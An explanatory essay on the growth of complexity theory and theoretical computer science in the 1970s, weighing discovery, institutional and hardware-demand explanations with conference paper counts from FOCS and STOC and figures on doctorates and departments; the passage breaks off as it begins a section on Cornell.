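# Conferences, departments and funding behind the growth of theoretical computer science in the 1970s

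## What grew in the 1970s, and the possible explanations

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of computation. It covers algorithms, the meaning of programs, and automata and formal languages (simple abstract machines and the sets of strings that they recognize). Computational complexity theory, a branch of the field, classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the mid-1960s complexity theory consisted of a few papers. By 1980 it had regular conferences, university posts, public funding, a standard guidebook and a famous open question, whether P equals NP. The main cause of this growth might have been one discovery, the new departments and grants, or the spread of computers, and each would have left different evidence.

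### Easy problems and hard ones

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a method takes grows with the length of its input. For an input of length n, one method might take n² steps and another 2ⁿ.

| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 36 years |
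| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

On the same machine, the n² method finishes an input of size 100 in a hundredth of a second. A machine a thousand times faster hardly helps the 2ⁿ method. In the same amount of time, the n² method can handle inputs some thirty times longer, while the 2ⁿ method can handle inputs only ten units longer.

For many practical problems, the obvious method is the slow kind, which tries every possibility. Karp (1986), in his Turing Award lecture, *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness*, described a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With only 20 cities, a computer that examines a million tours a second would need more than a thousand years to check them all. However, a huge number of possibilities does not make a problem hard. There are n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways to pair n men with n women, but an algorithm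 finds the pairing with the lowest total cost in about n³ steps and can handle thousands of people. A researcher who had failed to find a fast method for the salesman's problem could not tell whether none existed or he had missed it.

P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The pairing problem is in P. NP, short for "nondeterministic polynomial", is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One version of the salesman's problem asks whether a tour shorter than 1,000 miles exists. Finding such a tour may be hopeless, but checking a proposed one only requires adding up its length, so this version is in NP. Karp's short essay *P Versus NP* gives the example of Sudoku, where checking a filled grid is easy and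 filling it seems hard. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

A reduction translates one problem into another in a way that shows the second is at least as hard as the first. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 add up to 32, so asking whether they split into two groups with equal sums is equivalent to asking whether five parcels of those weights fit into two boxes that hold 16 each. The answer is yes, since 6 and 10 fit in one box and the rest in the other. A fast method for packing boxes would therefore also be a fast method for splitting numbers, so if splitting is hard, packing is hard too. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, recalls that his own first result in the subject, as a graduate student at MIT, was essentially this reduction, and that its triviality embarrassed him when he described it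 to Karp over lunch.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed in effect that such problems exist, by proving that satisfiability is one. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook's proof starts from any problem in NP and the machine that checks its solutions. He wrote a formula whose letters describe the machine's state, the tape square it is reading and the symbol on each square at each step. The formula's clauses require that the run start correctly, that each step follow from the last by the machine's rules, and that the run end in acceptance. The formula can therefore be satisfied exactly when some solution passes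 the check. It is only polynomially longer than the input, so writing it out is quick.

Once one problem is known to be NP-complete, it is much easier to prove that others are. Reductions can be composed, so to prove that another problem in NP is NP-complete, a researcher only has to reduce one known NP-complete problem to it.

### From 1965 to 1979

Karp dates the modern subject from *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), which sorted computations into classes by the number of steps they need. Both men worked at General Electric, and the research blog Computational Complexity (2012) quotes Hartmanis as finding the first mention of the idea in his logbook for 11 November 1962. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that for any time limit, some larger limit allows computations that the first does not, so the classes form an endless hierarchy. They also proved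 that multiplying the time limit by a constant does not change the class, because a machine that packs several tape symbols into one can do the work of two steps in one. The classes therefore do not depend on the speed of any actual computer. In the same year, the mathematician Jack Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm "good" if it runs in polynomial time.

Cook's paper linked this work to problems like the traveling salesman, though he was interested in automatic theorem proving and gave only a few examples. He thought it "worth spending considerable effort" to prove that his problem has no polynomial method. *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (Karp, 1972) then showed that classic unsolved problems of packing, covering, routing and scheduling either all have polynomial methods or none do. Karp counts 21 problems in his timeline, while Johnson counts 19 that were new. According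 to the blog's *Favorite Theorems* (2005), Cook got logicians interested in P versus NP, and Karp made the question matter to everyone else.

By December 1973 *On Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (Herrmann, 1973), an MIT report, had added new problems to the list and given simpler proofs for some of the old ones. In January 1974 Donald Knuth announced that "NP-complete", a write-in candidate, had won a postal vote on what to call such problems, beating his own proposals of "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous". Johnson, by then at Bell Labs, and his colleague Michael Garey began collecting results on file cards. By mid-1978 they had about 300 problems, most of those published by then. Their book, *Computers and Intractability*, came out in 1979. They had promised the publisher sales of 5,000 copies, and by 2012 it had sold more than 50,000.

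### What "growth" can mean

A field can grow in papers, people, paid posts, funding or courses, and one of these can grow without the others.

Funding best shows the difficulty of judging growth, because the result depends on whether it is measured in dollars or as a share of the budget. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), theory received 20 percent of the computing research budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder in the United States, in 1973 and 7 percent in 1996. Over the same years, the amount it received rose slightly in real dollars.

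An academic post can even take time away from writing papers. Karp headed the newly formed Computer Science Division at Berkeley from 1973 to 1975, which left him little time for research during a very active period in the subject he had just helped to start. Teaching can grow before anything else does. Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer added Cook's results to their algorithms course at MIT in the fall of 1971, within months of the paper and before any university could have created a post because of it.

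Counts of papers are also a poor measure of how many people worked on complexity theory, because an engineer who cites a hardness result has not changed fields. For *NP-completeness*, a retrospective from the mid-1990s, Papadimitriou searched the University of California's library catalog and found about 6,000 papers a year with "NP-complete" in the title, abstract or keywords, more than for "compiler" or "database". Some came from statistics and nuclear engineering. The search is good evidence of how far the concept had spread.

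The amount of growth also depends on which field is counted. If a hundred researchers move from automata theory to complexity theory, complexity theory grows by a hundred people but theoretical computer science stays the same size. Some of the explanations below address the growth of complexity theory, and others address the growth of theoretical computer science as a whole.

### Three explanations

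According to the discovery explanation, the field grew because NP-completeness gave a great many researchers something to work on. Operations research, circuit design and scheduling were full of combinatorial problems, and each could now become a paper. Karp (2010), in a new introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, says that he enjoyed constructing the reductions and that most were easy to find. Meyer recommended the box-packing problem to Johnson with the words "You don't need to know anything – you just have to be clever." The work seldom failed to produce a result because, as Papadimitriou stresses, few problems in NP resist classification as either polynomial or NP-complete. A proof of hardness also raised the question of how close a fast method can come to the best answer. Johnson showed that if one sorts the parcels by size and puts each, largest first, into the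 first box with room, the number of boxes is never more than about 22 percent above the minimum. The discovery explanation leaves out funding. Researchers needed employers as well as theorems to prove, and Johnson could continue this work after his doctorate because Bell Labs hired him.

The institutional explanation is that new departments needed professors, new conferences needed papers, and new grant programs needed proposals, so whatever theory was at hand would have expanded. The National Research Council reports that the NSF set up a program for theoretical computer science with its Office of Computing Activities in 1970, the year before Cook's paper. Thomas Keenan, who worked there, recalled that the staff believed a subject called a science had to have theory, and so encouraged some theoretical background in every proposal. The policy did not favor one theory over another. If this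 explanation is right, and Cook's theorem had come ten years later, the same people would have filled the same conferences with work on other topics. Institutions may account for the number of theorists, but they do not explain why so many of them turned to complexity.

One possible explanation is that cheaper hardware created demand for the theory. People ran larger computations, and the gap between n² and 2ⁿ grows with the size of the input. Hartmanis and Stearns wrote in 1965 that much of the work in their area was "stimulated by the rapidly growing importance of computation". Karp had met the problem at IBM, where from 1959 he worked in a group whose circuit-design program listed the possible circuits in order of cost and never got beyond toy cases. But a sentence about motives in a paper's introduction is weak evidence, since authors commonly put one there. Engineers with slow programs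 also want faster programs, not necessarily theorems. The founders of linear programming, as Karp describes them, called an algorithm efficient if it ran fast enough in practice. Their simplex method takes an exponential number of steps on contrived inputs but seldom takes many on real ones, and they were content to use it for decades without a theory that explained why.

### What each explanation would lead one to find

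The three explanations imply different timing. If discoveries caused the growth, papers on complexity should be few before 1971 and multiply within two or three years of Karp's paper, with posts and grants arriving later because universities and agencies take time to respond. If institutions caused it, growth should follow the opening of departments, meetings and grant programs, several of which came before Cook's paper, and should slow when hiring or funding slows, even if many problems remain unclassified. If demand caused it, growth should follow the number and size of computers in use, with no particular change in 1972.

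The historian Michael Mahoney notes in *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature* that by 1970 theoretical computer science had its own heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, textbooks and a research agenda. The later discovery of NP-completeness therefore cannot have created the field, though it may have created most of what complexity theory became. Timing alone will not settle whether it did, because the NSF program, Cook's theorem and Karp's list all fall within about two years, and an NSF grant partly supported Karp's 1972 research.

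Comparing complexity theory with rival subjects is a sharper test. Automata theory and program semantics had access to the same departments and the same grant program. If institutions expanded whatever subjects were available, these should have grown alongside complexity theory. If the discovery mattered most, rival subjects should have stagnated or shrunk while complexity theory grew, except for neighboring ones that could use the result, such as the study of approximate solutions. If demand mattered most, the subjects most relevant to programmers' costs should have grown most. These are the analysis of algorithms and the theory of parsing, which according to the National Research Council turned writing a compiler's parser from a job for a large team into homework.

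Ronald Book, a formal language theorist at Yale, wrote in the mid-1970s that his subject and automata theory had received attention for fifteen years but that the main interest had recently moved elsewhere. This fits the discovery explanation, but less well given Papadimitriou's remark that many computer scientists already felt in the 1960s that automata theory had run its course. If people already wanted to leave the field before 1971, Cook's and Karp's work determined where they went, and something else determined how many theorists there were. In that case the total number of theorists should rise smoothly through the early 1970s while complexity theory's share jumps.

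The last comparison is between countries. Anyone with a good library could read Cook and Karp. If the discovery was enough, complexity theory should have appeared within a few years wherever mathematicians could follow the proofs, even in places with few computer science departments and no grant program. If institutions drove the growth, countries with the idea but without the posts should have lagged. The most telling case is the Soviet Union, where Leonid Levin arrived at NP-completeness independently at about the same time. If demand drove the growth, countries that did more computing should have moved ahead, even if their mathematicians were weaker.

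## The two main conferences, FOCS and STOC

From 1969, American theorists of computing had two general meetings a year. The IEEE, an engineers' society, sponsors the autumn meeting, called FOCS (Foundations of Computer Science) since 1975. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs the spring meeting, STOC (Symposium on Theory of Computing). Both published the papers they accepted, so one can trace subjects within the same venue before and after Cook's theorem.

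### From switching circuits to foundations

The autumn symposium first met in Chicago in October 1960, as part of the National Electronics Conference. A subcommittee of electrical engineers organized it under the name "Switching Circuit Theory and Logical Design". Switching circuits are built from on-off elements such as relays and logic gates. dblp's *1st SWCT 1960* lists nine papers from the meeting, including a design for a 24-bit adder and a study of diode logic gates. The organizers printed no separate volume that year, and according to IEEE most of the papers appeared in the second half of the 1961 proceedings.

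In 1966 the organizers renamed the meeting "Switching and Automata Theory", or SWAT. *Happy Fiftieth Birthday FOCS* (Lipton, 2009) reprints the list of 28 papers, at least half of which are still about circuits. The program now also included papers on grammars and languages, and the first paper listed is Daniel Younger's method for analyzing context-free languages in n³ steps. (A context-free language is one that a grammar can generate using rules that each replace a single symbol. The syntax of most programming languages is roughly of this kind.) The 1967 meeting opened with papers on grammars (dblp, *8th SWAT 1967*), and the 1968 meeting opened with papers on sequential circuits (dblp, *9th SWAT 1968*).

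Accounts of the last renaming differ by a year. Miller (2009), in *A Brief History of the IEEE/CS Technical Committee on Mathematical Foundations*, says the SWAT name lasted "through 1975", while IEEE gives 1975 as the first year of the new name. The proceedings titles collected in dblp's *IEEE Annual Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS)* confirm IEEE's date. The volume for New Orleans in October 1974 is the 15th symposium on Switching and Automata Theory, and the volume for Berkeley in October 1975 is the 16th on Foundations of Computer Science. Miller also counts the renamed meeting as the 16th, so only his year is wrong.

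IEEE attributes the conference's name change from SWAT to FOCS to its "greatly increased breadth". Lipton remembers a business meeting where people wanted to drop the abbreviation SWAT, and he thinks, but is not sure, that the language theorist Emily Friedman proposed FOCS.

### SIGACT and the first STOC

The ACM came to theory late, in 1968, when Patrick Fischer founded its special interest committee on automata and computability theory. Fischer had spoken on Turing machines at the autumn symposium in 1963 and 1964. The committee's newsletter began in April 1969 as *SICACT News*, with a C for "committee". The fourth issue announced that the committee had been promoted to a "group", hence SIGACT. According to SIGACT's list of past editors, the first issue had a column by Fischer as chairman, an article on automata theory at Illinois, a report on the previous autumn's SWAT, and a review by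 the editor, Jurg Nievergelt, of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on perceptrons.

Larry Reeker edited the newsletter from 1970 to 1978, continuing as he moved from Ohio State to Oregon and then to Arizona. The first ten issues had plain white paper covers. The eleventh had a thick green cover, which SIGACT's list calls "a major step toward respectability".

The first STOC met at Marina del Rey, California, on 5–7 May 1969. Fischer edited the proceedings with Seymour Ginsburg and Michael Harrison, both formal language theorists. More than half of the 31 papers listed in dblp's *1st STOC 1969* are on grammars, languages and abstract machines. Cook presented a paper on pushdown machines, which are automata whose only memory is a stack.

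According to Miller, a second conference was welcome because the autumn symposium had become a leading place to present results and getting a paper in had grown harder, a problem STOC "somewhat alleviated." He adds that both meetings served the same people. The programs support both points. Eight of the 40 authors at the first STOC also had papers at SWAT that October. The autumn meeting took 28 papers in 1966 and 26 in 1969, so the 31 at STOC roughly doubled the number of places in a year.

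This doubling came two years before Cook's theorem, and the number of places then changed little for several years. The two meetings together accepted 57 papers in 1969, 50 in 1971 and 59 in 1975. They expanded only later in the decade, reaching 80 papers in 1979. Any places complexity theory gained at these meetings in the early 1970s therefore came mostly at the expense of other topics.

STOC remained competitive. The encyclopedia article *Symposium on Theory of Computing* gives its average acceptance rate as 31 percent over 1970–2012, though that average doesn't show how strong the competition was in the early years. The same article reports that in 1984 Johnson counted regular attendance at STOC and FOCS among the things that define a theoretical computer scientist.

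### Sorting the papers

The online bibliography dblp lists the titles for each meeting, and one can sort them by subject. Any such sorting needs a rule, and this one uses five subjects and a remainder:

- **Complexity** takes titles about how much time, memory or other resources a computation needs, about classes defined by such limits, or about whether a method is the best possible.
- **Algorithms** takes methods and data structures for particular problems, such as sorting or matching.
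- **Automata and languages** takes abstract machines, grammars, formal languages and parsing, which is working out the structure of a string from a grammar.
- **Circuits** takes the design and testing of switching circuits and of sequential machines, which are circuits with memory.
- **Programs** takes the meaning and correctness of programs, compilers, databases, and processes that run side by side.

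Each paper counts once. A paper whose title is about computing resources, such as time or memory, goes under complexity even if the computation concerns grammars. Other papers go under the main object named in their titles. If a title gives no clue, the paper goes under the same topic as its neighbors on the program. Papers with titles about "real-time" machines go under automata, though real time is strictly a time limit.

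dblp's *3rd STOC 1971* lists 23 papers from the May 1971 meeting, which later became famous because Cook presented his theorem there. Twelve, about half the program, are on formal language theory, covering grammars, automata and parsers. Four count as complexity: Cook's, one by Robert Constable and Hartmanis on speed-up, one by Edward Robertson on complexity classes, and one by Michael Machtey on "primitive recursive classes". Machtey's title is vague, but his paper is included here because it was scheduled between Constable and Hartmanis's and Robertson's at the end of the program. Four count as algorithms, including Charles Fiduccia's on fast matrix multiplication. Two are about programming, and the last, on a mathematical theory of parenthesis-free notation, fits none of these categories.

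The table below shows the results of the same procedure for nine more programs. The sources are the first STOC's listing and, from dblp, *5th SWCT 1964*, *10th SWAT 1969*, *11th SWAT 1970*, *12th SWAT 1971*, *7th STOC 1975*, *16th FOCS 1975*, *11th STOC 1979* and *20th FOCS 1979*.

| Meeting | Papers | Circuits | Automata and languages | Complexity | Algorithms | Programs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
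| Autumn 1964 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring 1969 | 31 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn 1969 | 26 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Autumn 1970 | 25 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Spring 1971 | 23 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn 1971 | 27 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Spring 1975 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Autumn 1975 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Spring 1979 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
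| Autumn 1979 | 43 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

Classifying papers by title can cause errors in either direction. Walter Savitch's paper at the first STOC, "Deterministic Simulation of Non-Deterministic Turing Machines", counts here as automata theory, though it is a landmark of complexity theory. Savitch proved that a deterministic machine can do the same work as a nondeterministic one, which may guess, using at most the square of the memory. The full version, published in a journal the next year, had "tape complexities" in its title and would have counted as complexity. Conversely, Ginsburg and Nancy Lynch's "Comparative Complexity of Grammar Forms" (1975) counts as complexity, though it is about the size of grammars.

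Another reader applying the same rule would probably classify three or four papers at each meeting differently. That makes differences between small, similar counts meaningless, but it could not explain the difference between 18 papers on automata and languages and none.

### What happened to automata and formal languages

In 1969, 31 of the 57 papers at the two conferences were on automata and languages. The number fell to 18 of 50 in 1971, seven of 59 in 1975 and three of 80 in 1979. One of those last three was a history, Sheila Greibach's "Formal Languages: Origins and Directions".

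The rule exaggerates the fall somewhat. Some of the papers counted under complexity are about the computational resources needed to process languages and machines. Counting these under languages and machines instead would give 12 papers in 1975 and six in 1979. The subject would still have fallen from over half the program to under a tenth. Ronald Book's complaint in the mid-1970s that the main interest had moved elsewhere was accurate, at least for these two meetings.

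A subject can disappear from a conference for at least three reasons. Its problems may be solved, or its researchers may change subject or go to other conferences.

Parsing looks like the first case. In October 1970 SWAT had a whole session of five papers on parsing and syntax-directed translation, and STOC had three papers on parsers the following spring. In 1975 only one title mentioned parsers, and in 1979 none did. By then the problem was largely solved. This doesn't fit well with the idea that demand drives a field, since parsing was about as useful to programmers as theory got.

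For the second case, the lists of authors help. Eight people who had papers at the 1969 meetings had papers again at the 1979 ones. Six of the eight had written on automata or languages in 1969, and their later topics are as follows:

| Author | 1969 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred Aho | grammars, classes of languages | communications protocols |
| Stephen Cook | pushdown machines | time and memory needed to accept certain languages |
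| Michael Fischer | precedence and context-sensitive languages | sharing resources when processes fail |
| Sheila Greibach | families of languages | history of formal languages |
| S. Rao Kosaraju | recognizing languages, string grammars | search, parallel graph algorithms, queues |
| Jeffrey Ullman | grammars, classes of languages | packet switching, protocols, databases |

So the prominent language theorists who stayed at these conferences mostly left the subject for different areas. None of the six moved to NP-completeness, unless one counts Cook, and some had begun to leave language theory before anyone could have been following him. In October 1971 Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer presented "Economy of Description by Automata, Grammars, and Formal Systems", on how much shorter a description gets if one allows a stronger device. For example, a nondeterministic finite automaton can be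 exponentially smaller than any deterministic one that accepts the same strings. The paper still deals with automata and grammars, but its question is quantitative, as in complexity theory.

Eight people is a small share of the more than one hundred authors at the two 1979 meetings, so nearly everyone on those programs had entered the field, or at least first had a paper accepted at these conferences, during the decade. The change of subject was largely a change of people, and newcomers choose their subjects when they choose a thesis.

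The third possibility, that formal language theorists took their work elsewhere, is harder to rule out. They had new places to present it, notably a European conference on automata, languages and programming that began in Paris in 1972, and Miller notes that many of the newer theory conferences specialize. Counts from FOCS and STOC can show that work on automata became less common at the general meetings, but counts from the specialized conferences would be needed to show that the subject shrank.

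The organizers may have contributed to the change. Two of the three editors of the first STOC proceedings, Ginsburg and Harrison, were language theorists. By 1973, according to dblp's *Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC)*, the seven editors included Karp, Allan Borodin, Robert Floyd and Constable, who had all worked on complexity or algorithms. The editors probably also chose the papers, and if so, people who had changed subject were now selecting for the new one. Harrison was still an editor, so the language theorists had not all been replaced.

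### Did complexity rise before or after 1971?

The number of papers on complexity rose twice, the first time before Cook's 1971 paper. The autumn conference had one in 1964, by Hartmanis and Stearns. In 1969 the two conferences together had 12, about a fifth of all their papers, and nine of those were at the first STOC.

These early papers were about complexity in general. Manuel Blum's paper was about speed-up, the discovery that some computable functions have no best program, because every program for them can be replaced by a much faster one. Borodin's was about gaps in the hierarchy that Hartmanis and Stearns had found. He showed that for any computable way of enlarging a time limit, say from t to 2ᵗ, there is some peculiar limit t for which the enlargement allows no new computations. Results like these concerned all computable functions at once, or functions constructed for the purpose,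 so they did not help anyone who wanted to know whether a particular scheduling problem was hard.

The autumn program had three complexity papers each year from 1969 to 1971, while the number of algorithms papers rose from none in 1969 to one in 1970 and eight in 1971. Those eight include two of the best-known papers in the subject. Robert Tarjan's paper was on depth-first search, which explores a network by following each path as far as it goes before backing up. The search looks at each connection only a fixed number of times, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the network. John Hopcroft and Karp gave a method that pairs as many members of two groups as possible in about n^(5/2) steps.

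That meeting took place five months after Cook presented his theorem, but these papers do not depend on it. Both problems have fast methods, and the papers were about making them faster. By then, the number of language papers at the autumn meeting had already fallen from 13 in 1969 to six. The decline of automata theory, and the rise of some of the topics that replaced it, began before NP-completeness could have had much effect.

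The second rise came afterwards and was much larger. Complexity went from seven of 50 papers in 1971 to 27 of 59 in 1975, and its share was about the same in 1979. Both the jump and its timing are what the discovery explanation predicts.

The subjects of the 1975 papers complicate this account. None of the 59 titles contains the phrase "NP-complete". About half of the 27 complexity papers deal with the number of arithmetic operations, comparisons or circuit elements that a particular task requires. Wolfgang Paul, for instance, proved that certain functions of n bits need at least 2.5n gates. Work of this kind was under way before Cook's theorem. Hopcroft and L. R. Kerr had proved some simple programs optimal at SWAT in 1969, and Philip Spira had written on the time needed to compute Boolean functions at the first STOC. A handful of the 1975 papers do center on reductions, such as Shimon Even,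 Alon Itai and Adi Shamir's on the difficulty of timetables. Even and Tarjan gave a combinatorial problem that is complete for polynomial memory, the analogue of NP-completeness for a class that contains NP.

NP-completeness may still have contributed more to the rise than the titles suggest. A theorist who proved in 1975 that some function needs 2.5n gates may have hoped to build on that to prove that satisfiability needs exponentially many, which would show that P and NP differ. If so, Cook and Karp gave an old line of work new importance. Settling this would require reading the papers' introductions or asking their authors.

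The term "NP-complete" eventually reached the program. dblp's listing of the 8th STOC (1976) begins with a paper by Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz on the complexity of the traveling salesman problem, followed by "Some NP-Complete Geometric Problems", by Garey, Ronald Graham and Johnson. But in 1979 the term appears in only one of 80 titles. By then, routine proofs that one more problem is NP-complete had become too easy for a selective conference, which is probably why Garey and Johnson could fill a book with them while the conferences carried few. Most of the thousands of papers that Papadimitriou later found in his library search must have appeared elsewhere.

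The discovery explanation also predicts growth in work on approximate solutions. Lipton remarks that almost no early papers were about approximation, because researchers had not yet learned to "lower the bar" when exact answers were out of reach. The programs include little of this work even later. Daniel Kleitman and Michael Krieger had a paper on packing boxes in two dimensions in 1975, and one title from 1979 contains the word "approximate". If work on approximation grew quickly after 1972, it did not do so at FOCS and STOC.

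Papers on programs are the best evidence for the institutional explanation. They did not depend on NP-completeness, and their number rose from five in 1969 to 15 in 1979, faster than the meetings grew. Several of the later ones are about databases and communicating processes, which were new subjects. New theorists with new conference places therefore expanded some subjects that had no major theorem, though automata theory declined despite having the same access to the conferences.

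### Falling circuit costs

Miller's own explanation for the change in focus is hardware. Circuits were expensive in the early 1960s, so the symposium concentrated on finding the smallest circuit for a given logical function, and on finite automata, which were used to design the control sections of computers. As circuits became cheaper, using fewer of them mattered less. People ran larger computations, time and memory became the limiting factors, and theorists turned to the efficiency of computation.

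He was well placed to see this. He surveyed asynchronous logic for the symposium in 1963, wrote on parallel programs for it in 1971, and co-wrote a paper on the computing power of asynchronous structures in 1975, as his own work moved from circuits toward computation. But he wrote his account some four decades after the events, and he gives no prices.

The counts fit the first half of the account well. Papers on circuits at the autumn meeting fell from 17 of 25 in 1964 to eight of 26 in 1969, then to six, five, and finally none in 1975. STOC never had any. The decline at the autumn meeting was steady, as one would expect if it was caused by a price that fell every year, and most of it happened before Cook's 1971 paper.

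The second half fits less well. Cheap hardware can explain why theorists stopped minimizing circuits, and perhaps why finite automata lost some of their appeal. But grammars and languages were useful for compilers, and cheaper computers meant more programming and a greater need for compilers. Falling prices should have helped formal language theory, yet it collapsed. Gradually falling prices also don't easily explain why eight papers on algorithms appeared in a single autumn, though the numbers are too small to put much weight on the jump.

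Work on circuits continued after 1971, the last year in the table with any circuit papers. Engineers still designed and tested circuits, and they could publish elsewhere, including at a separate symposium on fault-tolerant computing that began that year. Part of the old subject also came back under the heading of complexity, where four of the 1975 papers are about the size of circuits or logical formulas. An engineer in 1964 who looked for the smallest circuit for a function was asking nearly the same question as Vaughan Pratt in 1975, who studied how the choice of basic operations affects the size of Boolean expressions. The engineer wanted to build the circuit and keep its price down, while the theorist wanted to know how small any circuit could be.

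### The IBM symposium of 1972 and the journals

Karp presented his list of problems at a three-day Symposium on the Complexity of Computer Computations, rather than at FOCS or STOC. The symposium took place in March 1972 at IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and was sponsored by IBM and the Office of Naval Research. Miller, who later wrote about the history of FOCS, edited the proceedings with his IBM colleague James Thatcher.

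Karp's paper appeared alongside others that had nothing to do with NP-completeness. Volker Strassen spoke on evaluating rational functions, Michael Rabin spoke on solving linear equations, and Hopcroft and Tarjan contributed a fast test for whether two planar graphs have the same structure. Less than a year after Cook's paper, an industrial laboratory had thus held a meeting devoted to the amount of work computations require. Most of the program was about arithmetic and graphs, and the subject already had an audience when Karp presented his reductions.

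The effect on the regular conferences was not immediate. Seven months later, most papers in the opening session of the 13th SWAT (1972), as listed in dblp, were on program schemes, which are programs with the specific operations left blank. The session's one complexity paper, by Meyer and Robert Moll, was on classes of recursive functions, in the style of work from 1969.

New journals also appeared in these years. Hartmanis and Stearns had published in 1965 in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, a general mathematics journal. The *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* began in 1967, four years before Cook's theorem. The *SIAM Journal on Computing* began in 1972, in the same month as Karp's lecture, so its founders must have planned it without knowing of his list. Only *Theoretical Computer Science*, which began in 1975, could have been influenced by NP-completeness,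 and its founder, the French theorist Maurice Nivat, worked on languages and the meaning of programs.

Theorists often presented a result at a conference before publishing it in full in a journal. Many conference papers were labelled "extended abstract" or "preliminary version", and Lipton explains that authors did this so that a journal would still accept the finished paper. Five of the 31 titles at the first STOC carry such a label. Tarjan called his 1971 paper on depth-first search a "working paper", and the full version appeared the next year in the first volume of the *SIAM Journal on Computing*. The *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* printed a selection of papers from the May 1978 STOC in April 1980, so a theorist who relied on journals could learn of results almost two years after those who attended the conference.

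## Departments, doctorates and jobs

Nearly everyone on the 1979 FOCS and STOC programs had first appeared there in the 1970s. These newcomers needed doctorates and then jobs, and American universities offered few of either in computer science in the mid-1960s. They awarded six doctorates in the subject in 1964–65, compared with 240 in 1979–80.

### How many departments and doctorates

Those two figures come from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022), a federal table that covers every year since 1964–65. Every second year looks like this:

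| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | 89 | 19 |
| 1967–68 | 459 | 36 |
| 1969–70 | 1,544 | 107 |
| 1971–72 | 3,402 | 167 |
| 1973–74 | 4,756 | 198 |
| 1975–76 | 5,652 | 244 |
| 1977–78 | 7,201 | 196 |
| 1979–80 | 11,154 | 240 |

The number of bachelor's degrees rose throughout the decade, but most of the growth in doctorates came by 1973. Universities awarded 196 doctorates in 1972–73 and between 196 and 244 a year for the rest of the decade. In 1980 a computer science student took about six years of registered study to get from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, according to the National Academies' *Computing the Future* (1992). If students took about as long a few years earlier, most of the class of 1973 had started by 1968, before Cook's theorem introduced NP-completeness, so the theorem cannot have attracted them to computer science.

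By the summer of 1971, a few weeks after Cook presented his paper, American universities had awarded 398 doctorates in computer science since the count began. Over the next eight years they awarded another 1,666. Cook and Karp published as the first large generation of doctoral students was looking for thesis topics, so their work on NP-completeness could affect what those students chose. The effects of the idea and of the growing departments are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

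The yearly number of doctorates nearly quadrupled, from 64 in 1968–69 to 236 in 1978–79, while the number of papers at the two main theory conferences rose by only about 40 percent. Most of the new doctorate holders must have worked in other areas of computing, published elsewhere or had their papers rejected.

Counts of departments are less complete. *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education*, a survey from about 1970, found that the number of degree programs doubled between 1966–67 and 1969–70 and that the number of graduates quadrupled. The growth in graduates agrees with the federal table, where degrees at all levels rise from 709 to 3,110 over the same years. Many of those programs taught data processing and trained no researchers. Denning (1981), then president of the ACM, reported in *Eating Our Seed Corn* that the United States had 60 departments granting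 doctorates in 1975 and 77 in 1980.

None of these totals separates theory from the rest of computer science. The annual survey that Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh ran with Samuel Conte of Purdue came closest. Its report for 1975–76, *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science*, broke down the degrees by specialty. But the survey began in 1970, so it doesn't show whether theory's share was rising or falling in the years before Cook's paper.

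Official categories also tended to make theorists hard to count. Curtis, a senior official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), wrote in *Computer Manpower* (1982) that until shortly before then the foundation's only category for computer scientists had been "computing theory", a subdivision of mathematics. The NSF also classified departments with compound names by the first part of the name, so it did not count the departments of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and Berkeley, both leading centers of theory, as computer science departments. The Taulbee survey covered departments with "computer science" in their names but left out programs inside mathematics departments. A separate national survey of new doctorate recipients did not distinguish computer science from mathematics until 1978, according to an NSF note.

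Three official counts of computer science doctorates for 1980 range from 218 to 240. The differences are negligible compared with the rise from six, but they matter more for a small specialty like theory. A few dozen people with mathematics degrees could noticeably change the total for theory, and none of the computer science counts includes them.

### Cornell and the other centers

Hartmanis left General Electric in 1965, the year his paper with Stearns appeared, to chair a new graduate department of computer science at Cornell. In a 2009 interview edited by Len Shustek, he recalled that the company had everything it needed to become a dominant computer maker but mishandled the opportunity. To him, the excitement in the subject seemed to be shifting to the universities.

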